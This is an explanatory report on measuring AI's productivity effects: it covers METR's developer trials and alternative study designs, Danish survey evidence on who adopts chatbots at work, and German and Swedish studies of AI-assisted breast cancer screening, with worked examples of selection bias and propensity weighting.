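All this assumes that developers know where AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its participants expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The next table keeps the same invented developer and changes only which tasks are missing.

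| Tasks withheld | Average saving the trial would find |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Half of those where AI saves 50% | 16% |
| All of those where AI saves 50% | 5% |
| Half of those where AI saves 5%, in the mistaken belief that it saves most there | 31% |

Developers could be far too optimistic about AI overall and still be right about which tasks it helps with most. METR's estimate would then be too low, as METR believes. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, partly tests this. It finds that AI saved an average of 6 per cent of the time across all tasks in the second trial, with savings of 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest.

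This result fits METR's argument but supports it only weakly. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because higher cut-offs gave larger differences, and reports no margins of error. Selecting tasks by a predicted saving of an hour also favors long tasks, which may differ in other ways.

In the reanalysis, the highest estimated saving for any developer is 25 per cent. The analyst then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This produces an overall saving of about 20 per cent. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so this figure is an illustration rather than a corrected result. It is generous to assume that half of all developers would save as much as the best performer among 57, especially as that developer's figure is probably partly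 due to luck. But the true saving could also be higher than 20 per cent, because developers who refused to take part could have saved more than anyone who agreed to.

### Six proposed replacements

METR has proposed six other ways to measure AI's effect on developers. One is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or cheat. Higher pay would help, but the larger the effect researchers want to measure, the more they would have to pay. At the old rate, METR would have to pay a developer $3,000 to do the 20-hour task by hand, when the developer could finish it with AI in a morning. A short experiment would also tend to leave out long projects, where agents may save the most time.

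Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer avoid the random assignment by withholding particular tasks. But METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, since those who dislike working without AI half the time will dislike doing it all the time even more. The comparison would also be less precise, because with 57 developers it would rest on about 28 people in each group instead of several hundred tasks.

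METR also proposes studying records of developers' ordinary work, which doesn't require a group working without AI. It had already tried this on its own staff. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates implied that AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, because people use an agent when they expect it to help and for work they would otherwise skip. In one employee's sample of eight pull requests, about three and a half were work that nobody would have done by hand.

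Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to OpenAI's public code for its Codex agent and similarly warns that the result overstates the productivity gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses larger records to follow 718 whole firms, but firms also choose when to adopt AI.

METR also proposes questionnaires, which are even cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two of the questions. METR could check the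 public work of two of these seven, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Surveys also have a selection problem. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. No one can yet correct the answers for overconfidence, either. When METR published the survey, it knew of only one study, its own first trial, that had measured both perceived and actual speed in the same people.

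The survey suggests why $50 an hour was not enough. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, and would like to repeat it with a real chance of losing access. The answers could also improve the experiments. If researchers knew each developer's price for going without AI, they could pay it and collect data on the people who now refuse.

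Another proposal is to give everyone the same task, with or without AI. This stops developers from choosing easy or hard tasks, but some would still refuse to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model and randomising which one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

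Nobody in this pilot had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends such comparisons but warns that researchers tend to pick tasks that are useful and easy to grade, and AI companies train their next models on the same sort of task. The measured improvement may therefore exceed what people get in the rest of their work. The post also suggests timing people with AI on tasks that others did before AI existed, though most of those tasks are now dated, and current models can do many of them alone.

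METR's last proposal is to keep testing agents without human developers, which removes this kind of selection because no developer has to agree to take part. These tests measure what an agent can do on a chosen set of tasks, but not whether a developer would pick suitable work for it or notice its mistakes.

### What "without AI" means when AI writes the code

Even if no developer refused to take part in a trial, researchers would still have to choose which tasks to compare. AI changes what people choose to work on, so a developer's tasks today differ from the same developer's tasks in 2021. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the gain from AI: the time saved on the tasks people used to do, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of what they produce.

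METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and splits the time equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer therefore produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day without AI, and 4 of each with it. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

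| What the comparison holds fixed | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old tasks: 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 8 | 4.8 | 1.7 times |
| The value of the new output | 17.9 | 8 | 2.2 times |
| The new tasks: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 24 | 8 | 3 times |

All three gains describe the same engineer with the same tool. The last is the largest because it includes pull requests that the engineer would not have written if each had taken five hours. METR calls an extreme case a "Cadillac task", a project that may be worth little and that someone takes on only because AI reduces the time it takes. Logs of AI use contain many such tasks, so estimates based on them tend to fall near the bottom row. METR suspects that its own two trials fall somewhere between the old tasks and the new ones. The ranking in the table also assumes that people know how much AI helps them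 with each task, which the developers in the first trial did not.

At the leading AI companies, the old tasks are receding quickly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that people there now write very little code by hand, and tries to work out what this means for research at Anthropic. The company's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in research output at

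8^0.5 = 2.8 times

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same result, or produce code of little use. In the first trial, developers wrote more code when they could use AI, but they also took longer. Researchers may also spend more time coding because AI has made it fun, in which case the amount of code reflects what they enjoy as well as what their research needs.

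"Without AI" in this calculation means Anthropic as it was several years ago. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also has to compare the company with its own past. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

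There is no control group for these figures. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but separating AI's contribution from other changes requires judgement. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Comparing a company with its past is also different from taking AI away from it now. Developers who have relied on agents for a year may be out of practice, as Becker and colleagues warned in 2025, and AI would then look more useful partly because their unaided work had got worse. They may also be responsible for a lot of code that an agent wrote and no one has read closely. A trial that took their agents away for a month would measure how much they now depend on AI, which could be far more than they have gained from it. Comparing one model with the next avoids this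 problem and is closer to the choice developers face, but it cannot show how much AI has contributed in total.

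## Who takes up AI at work when nobody assigns it

Most people who use AI at work are not part of any trial, and a chatbot company's logs leave out workers who never use its product. Denmark has unusually good data on both users and non-users. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can send a survey to any worker's official digital mailbox and link the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used this system in late 2023 and again in late 2024 to survey workers in eleven occupations where chatbots could save time, including teachers, office clerks, accountants and software developers.

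### Less experienced but better paid

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, analysed about 18,000 replies to the first survey. A year after ChatGPT's release, 41 per cent of these workers had used it for work, ranging from 12 per cent of financial advisers to 65 per cent of marketing staff. The table compares workers in the same occupation, and each row adjusts for the differences shown in the other rows.

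| Difference between two workers | Difference in the chance of having used ChatGPT for work |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | −7 points |
| Ten more years in the occupation | −6 points |
| Twice the earnings in 2022 | +6 points |
| A woman instead of a man | −14 points |

ChatGPT users earned more in 2022 than non-users, but using it cannot explain why, because it came out at the very end of that year. Comparing workers by pay alone hides most of the difference, because well-paid workers tend to be older and more experienced, and such workers use ChatGPT less. In that comparison, a doubling of earnings goes with only about 1.5 points more use. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that, among workers of similar age and experience, the more able ones took up ChatGPT faster.

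Whether weaker workers use AI more depends on whether "weaker" means less experienced or lower paid. Danish workers who used AI were less experienced, like the beginners who gained most in customer service, but they earned more than others at the same stage of their careers.

The gender gap was 16 points before adjustment and 12 points between men and women who worked in the same place and did similar tasks, so differences in their jobs explain only a small part of it.

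### Why people who expected to save time did not use it

In Denmark, workers who used ChatGPT were only slightly more optimistic about it than those who didn't. Users thought it could halve the time needed for 33 per cent of their tasks, and non-users thought it could do so for 31 per cent. The gap would be much larger if people took up AI according to what they expected to gain. Even among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only 23 per cent planned to use it within the next two weeks.

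When asked to explain their reluctance, 42 per cent of these workers said they needed training and 36 per cent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9 per cent feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. People who had already used ChatGPT mentioned training less often, so part of the stated need for it may be reluctance to try the tool.

The survey also included an experiment in which Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. These workers adjusted their own estimates accordingly, and the change lasted, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others over the next two weeks. This is good evidence that ignorance of the savings was not the main obstacle, at least in the short run. It also means that Danish non-users did not necessarily have little to gain.

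Women expected about the same savings as men. Among workers who saw large savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45 per cent of the women said they needed training, while men more often cited employers' rules and confidential data.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) studied 595 business students in Norway. According to Imas's summary, men were 25 per cent more likely to be heavy users of AI, and the gap was widest among the highest-performing women. Women were more likely to regard AI as cheating and to give up if it failed the first time. The gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for such attitudes, though regular use may itself make people more relaxed about AI.

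### What changed when employers encouraged it

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses about 25,000 survey replies to compare similar workers whose employers had different chatbot policies. By the second survey, 43 per cent of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots and 6 per cent had one that banned them.

| Employer's policy | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
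|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | About 40% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7 per cent with none of these measures to 28 per cent with all three.

The gender gap in chatbot take-up was also smaller with encouragement. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports a gap of 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 with it. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the gap has to shrink as take-up approaches 100 per cent. Average take-up was 47 per cent without encouragement and 83 per cent with it. If men and women were equally numerous in each group, 59 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men had never used a chatbot without encouragement, compared with 19.5 and 14.5 per cent with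 it. On that assumption, women were about 1.3 times as likely as men to be non-users in both groups.

Training may narrow the gender gap in AI use more than encouragement does. The gap was 3.6 points where firms provided training, which also narrowed differences in daily use, whereas encouragement alone may have widened the gap among frequent users. Bans cut use to about a third of its usual level but left about 80 per cent of the gap, which suggests that men were more willing to ignore the bans.

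Employers did not choose their policies at random. Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained little of the variation within occupations, and their results barely changed when they controlled for workers' tasks. But managers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen on them. If so, the table overstates the effect of encouragement.

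Encouragement also changes who uses AI, and therefore the average benefit that users report. Suppose workers' potential savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours a month, and learning and using AI takes each of them effort equivalent to 6 hours a month. The 40 per cent who would save more than 6 hours use it, and they save 8 on average. If training reduces the effort to the equivalent of 2 hours, 80 per cent use it and the average saving falls to 6, although nobody saves less than before.

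Humlum and Vestergaard's general version of this model predicts that making AI easier to use will lower users' average benefit. But Danish users reported more benefit where employers encouraged chatbots, and the share who said they saved time was about 9 percentage points higher. Encouragement may have made the tools more useful, for example by letting people change how they worked, but employers may also have encouraged chatbots where they were already most useful.

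### Whether the gender gap has narrowed

Newer surveys mostly find smaller gaps than the first Danish one. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 South Korean workers. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries. *Who Benefits From AI? New Studies Offer an Answer* (Bailey, 2026) reports recent US Census Bureau figures for American adults.

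| Survey | What it measured | Men's lead over women |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, late 2023 | Had used ChatGPT for work, same occupation | 15.9 points |
| Denmark, late 2024 | Had used ChatGPT for work, same occupation | 12.3 points |
| Public employees, March 2025 | Had used any AI at work | 4 points |
| South Korea, mid-2025 | Use of generative AI, allowing for job, education and income | 6.7 points |
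| United States, 2026 | Had used AI | 9 points |

Only the two Danish rows come from surveys that asked the same kind of people the same question. The gender gap in them fell by 3.6 points in a year, while ChatGPT use rose from 40 to 49 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers' initiatives may explain much of the change. The small gap among public employees is weak evidence, because Esnaashari and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and women who sign up there may be unusually comfortable with technology. The gap may have continued to narrow after 2024, but these surveys cannot establish that.

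### Higher pay that came before the chatbot

Danish users earned more than non-users of the same age, sex and experience in the same occupation. In the second survey, the difference was about 9 per cent for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent for other users. Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether AI had caused the difference because the pay records go back to before ChatGPT. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in users' pay since November 2022 with the change in non-users' pay, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with agents' output.

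The remainder is the effect of AI only if users' and non-users' pay would have changed equally without chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard examined the months before ChatGPT and found that the whole pay gap already existed then, like the prior difference in the invented firm.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect of AI use on pay was close to zero. Monthly comparisons rule out effects above 3 per cent, and yearly averages rule out effects above 2 per cent. The results for hours worked were similar. Daily users and people who reported large benefits did no better.

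The 2 per cent limit may be too low because of how it corrects for earlier pay growth. Users' pay was already rising slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the yearly version subtracts a separate trend for users. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate this trend over the whole period, including the two years after the release, which means it can absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. They acknowledge this problem in their results on changes of occupation, but it also applies to pay. The safer limit is therefore 3 per cent.

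The comparison would also miss any effect that reached both users and non-users. Because everyone surveyed still worked in one of the eleven occupations in mid-2024, it leaves out people whom AI might have pushed out of them. To include those people, Humlum and Vestergaard followed everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently at employers that encouraged chatbots than at employers that did not.

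None of this means that chatbots saved no time. Users' answers imply savings of about 3 per cent of their working hours, ranging from 0.7 per cent for teachers to 6.1 per cent for marketing staff. Employers seldom pass on the full value of such gains. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an estimate by Balke and Lamadon (2022), from Swedish data, that 26 per cent of a change in a worker's own productivity reaches that worker's pay. On that basis a 3 per cent saving would raise pay by

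3 × 0.26 = 0.8 per cent

which is too small for the Danish comparison to detect.

Savings of 3 per cent also look small compared with the 15 per cent or more found in trials. One reason is that the typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Even on those days the saving was only 6 to 7 per cent, probably because much of the work did not suit a chatbot, whereas most trials used tasks that did.

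The one difference was that users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new, often better-paid occupation by the end of 2024. Chatbots may have helped them move. But the survey asked about chatbot use after the moves, so starting an unfamiliar job may instead have led them to use chatbots.

### Inside a job and across the workforce

Imas argues that experiments measure AI's potential gains, because researchers supply the tool, a suitable task and often some training. Voluntary use yields the realised gains, which depend on who takes up the tool, how well they use it and what support they have. If p is the share of workers who use AI, the argument in its simplest form is:

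potential gain per worker = p × (gain among users) + (1 − p) × (gain non-users would have had)

realised gain per worker = p × (gain among users)

Take-up can be low even when a firm has paid for the tool. Imas reports that in Chen and Stratton's records of software engineers, only about half had started using GitHub Copilot or Cursor 18 months after their firm bought licences. Engineers did 8.5 per cent more coding and finished tasks 8.7 per cent faster on average, yet output rose significantly only at firms whose main product was software. A retailer whose engineers maintain its website may have no use for more code. So both take-up and demand for the extra work limit a firm's gains from the tool.

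But the gain from voluntary use can exceed the potential gain from universal use. This happens when non-users would do worse with AI, as the experts in the invented firm would, which makes the second term negative.

Surveys of whole populations support Imas's other claim, that people with an existing advantage use AI more. In the US Census figures that Bailey reports, 77 per cent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 per cent in households earning under $25,000. The share was 75 per cent among people with a bachelor's degree and 33 per cent among those who had not finished high school.

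Within a single job, the pattern is often the reverse, with lower-rated or newer workers using AI more. At Alibaba, the worst-rated agents used suggestions about twice as often as the best-rated. At Microsoft, newer developers were more likely to try Copilot than those who had been there longer. The Microsoft experiment is evidence about voluntary use because developers were doing their ordinary work and many ignored the offer, although Imas describes it as one in which they received a specific coding task.

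Both patterns can hold at once because AI is much more useful in some jobs than in others. Here is an invented workforce with four equal-sized groups.

| | Junior analysts | Senior analysts | Junior shop staff | Senior shop staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $60,000 | $90,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Share using AI | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Gain in output among users | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
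| Average gain across the group | 16% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

In both jobs, juniors use AI more than seniors and gain more from it, so the gap between them narrows. But analysts as a whole gain 11 per cent and shop staff 2.5 per cent, so the gap between the two jobs widens. A survey that sorted these workers by pay would show 70 per cent of the better-paid half using AI, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

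In the Korean survey, Suh and Oh similarly found that well-educated workers were more likely to use generative AI, while less experienced users saved more time with it. Better-paid workers also used it more, but this link disappeared once Suh and Oh controlled for occupation, education and other characteristics. Graduates of four-year colleges were still 13 percentage points more likely to use it than people who had stopped at high school. Users saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, and those with ten years less experience saved about one percentage point more.

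Higher-paid Danes used ChatGPT more than lower-paid Danes in the same occupation, so differences between jobs don't fully explain who uses it. The pattern was weaker but still present when Humlum and Vestergaard compared colleagues at the same workplace. The type of tool may explain some of the contrast with Alibaba, since a Danish office clerk had to open ChatGPT and think of something to ask.

### Users' own reports of their gains

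Anthropic surveyed 81,000 users of its Claude chatbot. According to Bailey, the lowest- and highest-paid users reported the largest productivity gains, and low-paid users often said that AI let them do things they could not do before. Because the survey covered only people who used Claude, it does not show that AI helps low-paid workers in general about as much as high-paid ones.

The survey can't support that, because low-paid people who use Claude are an unusual group. In the Census figures, most adults in the poorest households had not recently used any AI, and people who tried Claude and found it useless are unlikely to answer a survey of its users. In the example where savings ran from 10 hours to zero, the first users saved an average of 8 hours, but the average across all workers would have been 5. A survey of those users would overstate the average effect by 60% even if everyone answered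 accurately.

Esnaashari and colleagues reduce one of these problems by including people who had stopped using AI. About 80 per cent of respondents who had used generative AI said it made them more productive, but only about 30 per cent said it had raised what was expected of them. That is a little surprising if the gains were large enough for managers to notice.

Users may also misjudge their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought AI had made them faster. Even users who accurately report saving time may not get more work done. Suh and Oh asked Korean users how much time they saved and how much their output changed, and found a correlation of only 0.008 between the two. They conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. But among Danish users who saved time, 85 per cent said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent mentioned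 breaks or leisure. The Korean correlation may be near zero partly because both figures are hard to estimate, and random errors in people's answers would weaken any link.

Suh and Oh also spread the savings over the whole workforce. About 37 per cent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, so a saving of 3.8 per cent among them comes to

0.374 × 3.8 = 1.4 per cent

of all working time. This is an estimate of the realised saving in mid-2025, if users judged it correctly. It doesn't reveal what the other 63 per cent would save if they started.

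Humlum and Vestergaard point out that if people who gain more from AI are more likely to use it, the 3 per cent saving that Danish users reported overstates what the average worker would save, and the gap between it and the trial results is even larger than it looks. The bias may be modest in Denmark, where users and non-users expected similar savings and employers' rules kept many people from using AI. It could be much larger among a chatbot company's customers, who can stop using the product if it doesn't help them.

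## Doctors and patients who choose when to consult AI

Danish office workers decided whether to use a chatbot at all, while radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme decided whether to use AI on each scan, sometimes after seeing how it had rated the scan. A Swedish trial that ran over much of the same period assigned AI at random, so breast screening offers a rare chance to compare voluntary use with an experiment.

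### How German radiologists picked their scans

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study, known as PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's scan. If either found something suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remained, they called the woman back for more tests (a recall).

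The 119 radiologists could report each scan in their usual software or in an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara. The viewer's worklist tags a scan as "normal" if the AI rates it very unlikely to show cancer. If the AI rates a scan as highly suspicious but the radiologist judges it normal, the viewer shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. Eisemann and colleagues counted a scan as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report in this viewer. The AI group included 260,739 scans, but for 59 per cent of them only one radiologist had used the viewer.

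During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that enlarging all four images of a scan together helps with difficult cases, and for much of the study the viewer could not do this. Another was that its annotations didn't display properly for colleagues who used other software, which was inconvenient when a suspicious scan needed discussion.

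The AI group therefore contained easier scans. The AI had tagged 59.4 per cent of the scans in that group as normal, compared with 53.3 per cent in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues called this bias severe and replaced their analysis plan. The AI's tags also gave radiologists some information about scans in the control group, because a radiologist who had finished the scans tagged normal and then switched software knew that none of the remaining ones had the tag.

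### Propensity weighting, step by step

The researchers corrected for this with propensity weighting. A scan's propensity is the probability that radiologists would read it with AI, given what the records show about it:

e(X) = probability that D = 1, given X

As before, D is 1 if they used AI. X stands for the recorded facts, which in PRAIM included only which radiologists read the scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. For example, a hypothetical clinic has one pair of radiologists and 20,000 scans. The AI tags half of the scans as normal, and the radiologists prefer to use the AI viewer for those.

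| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read with AI | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Scans read without AI | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Cancers found with AI | 8 | 48 |
| Cancers found without AI | 2 | 60 |
| Propensity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weight of each scan read with AI | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of each scan read without AI | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Among scans without the tag, radiologists found 12 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 10 per 1,000 without it. Among tagged scans, they found 1 per 1,000 either way. When the two groups are combined without any correction, AI looks harmful, because radiologists found 56 cancers in 12,000 scans with it (4.7 per 1,000) and 62 in 8,000 without it (7.8 per 1,000).

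The analyst first estimates each scan's propensity from the records. Next, each AI-supported scan gets a weight of 1 − e(X) and each of the others a weight of e(X), so the scans that count most are those read in the way that was less usual for their kind. Both groups then have the same make-up, equivalent to 1,600 tagged scans and 2,400 untagged ones. The last step is to compare the weighted detection rates:

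with AI: (8 × 0.2 + 48 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 7.6 per 1,000

without AI: (2 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.4) / 4,000 = 6.4 per 1,000

This version, called overlap weighting, gives little weight to scans that radiologists almost always read the same way. Going by PRAIM's published counts, 325 of the 547 combinations of radiologists had scans in both groups. The other combinations contribute almost nothing to the result, much as people who would ignore any offer contribute nothing to an estimate based on a lottery.

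### What the adjustment did to the German results

The table shows the rates per 1,000 women before and after weighting. The rows that adjust for the tag alone are a simple recalculation from the published counts that gives both groups the same share of "normal" scans as the two groups combined.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
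| Cancers found, adjusted for the tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for tag and radiologists | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for the tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag and radiologists | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5.7 to 30.8 per cent for the increase in detection and −6.5 to +1.7 per cent for the change in recalls. AI-supported reading found more cancers in every version of the comparison, but the recall result is less robust. Adjusting for the tag makes recalls with AI look worse, and only adjusting for radiologists removes the increase, presumably because those who used AI most already recalled more women. The claim that AI did not raise recalls therefore depends on how well the analysis compares the same radiologists with and without it.

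Eisemann and colleagues tried several alternative analyses, including adjusting for individual radiologists and for the women's age and breast density, and the results changed little. They do not list the date of the scan among the factors. If a radiologist became stricter or more lenient during the study while also using AI more, the effect of that change could be wrongly attributed to AI. Vara funded the study and helped design it and write it up, which is another reason to want confirmation from other research groups.

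### Choices that leave no record

Weighting balances only what the records contain. Suppose the invented clinic's AI does nothing at all, but some untagged scans have a faint shadow that the radiologists notice and nobody records. Cancer turns up in 30 per 1,000 of the scans with a shadow and 5 per 1,000 of the others, with or without AI. The radiologists like a second opinion on shadows, so 28 per cent of the untagged scans they read with AI have one, compared with 20 per cent of those they read without it. The detection rates are then

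with AI: 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 5 = 12 per 1,000

without AI: 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 10 per 1,000

These figures match the earlier ones, so the two clinics would have identical records and the same weighted result, even though AI helps in one and is useless in the other.

PRAIM's radiologists may instead have used AI more often for the easier scans. The tag sorts scans into only two groups, and those without it range from slightly unclear to alarming. Radiologists who opened an alarming scan might have switched to the usual software to use its zoom. In that case, the AI group would still have had easier scans after weighting, and AI's true benefit for detection would be larger than 18 per cent. The same choice would make AI's effect on recalls look better than it was, since easier scans lead to fewer recalls.

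To check for remaining bias, Eisemann and colleagues replaced AI with a simulated placebo in the analysis and found a 0.8 per cent difference in detection, which they take to mean that no bias remains. But the confidence interval runs from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so the result doesn't rule out a bias half as large as the effect they report. The placebo also can't reproduce choices that depended on unrecorded information.

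### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their scans read with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report on 105,915 women who attended screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each scan in the control group. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the control group's 109,692.

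*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some were visible on the scan and others grew later, but a screening method that misses more cancers should eventually lead to more interval cancers.

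| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | The radiologist, scan by scan | A random draw |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | Two, of whom one or both used it | One for most scans, two for high-risk ones |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 (weighted) | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 (weighted) | 20.9 and 19.4 |
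| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more cancers in both studies, 18 per cent more in Germany and 29 per cent more in Sweden, and neither study found a clear increase in recalls. Swedish recalls rose by 8 per cent, with a confidence interval from −1 to +17 per cent. The confidence intervals for detection overlap widely, so the German adjustment may have worked well.

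The agreement between MASAI and PRAIM is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the studies tested different things. MASAI compared AI plus fewer readings with ordinary double reading, while PRAIM kept two radiologists throughout. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read, whereas in PRAIM, Vara's alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan normal. The software also differed, the Swedish women included many in their forties, and radiologists in Germany recalled women at about twice the rate. The German estimate could easily have differed from the Swedish one even if it was unbiased, and could have been close to it by chance if it was biased.

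Even when AI use isn't voluntary, its effect on cancer detection depends heavily on how a screening programme uses it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, compares MASAI's 29 per cent increase in detection with the results of two other prospective trials. Detection rose by 4 per cent when AI replaced one of two radiologists in a Swedish trial, and by 14 per cent when it assisted a single radiologist in a Korean one. The reviewers calculated a combined figure but advise against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

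### What the two studies establish about safety

Before the trial, the MASAI researchers decided that they would accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. An increase of more than 18 per cent, or about three extra cases per 10,000 women, is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12 per cent fall clinically relevant in comments to Science Media Centre Spain for *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, rightly describes the fall as non-significant.

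Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. This is a real difference, but its formula makes it easy to misread:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the calculation is 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The AI group therefore had 65 more diagnoses in total, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same amount of disease. Most of these extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Earlier detection may save lives, but finding cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis) leads to needless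 treatment.

The types of cancer found partly indicate whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis. In Sweden, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. About half of these were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. In Germany's PRAIM study, about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women was in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry in the German results than in the Swedish ones.

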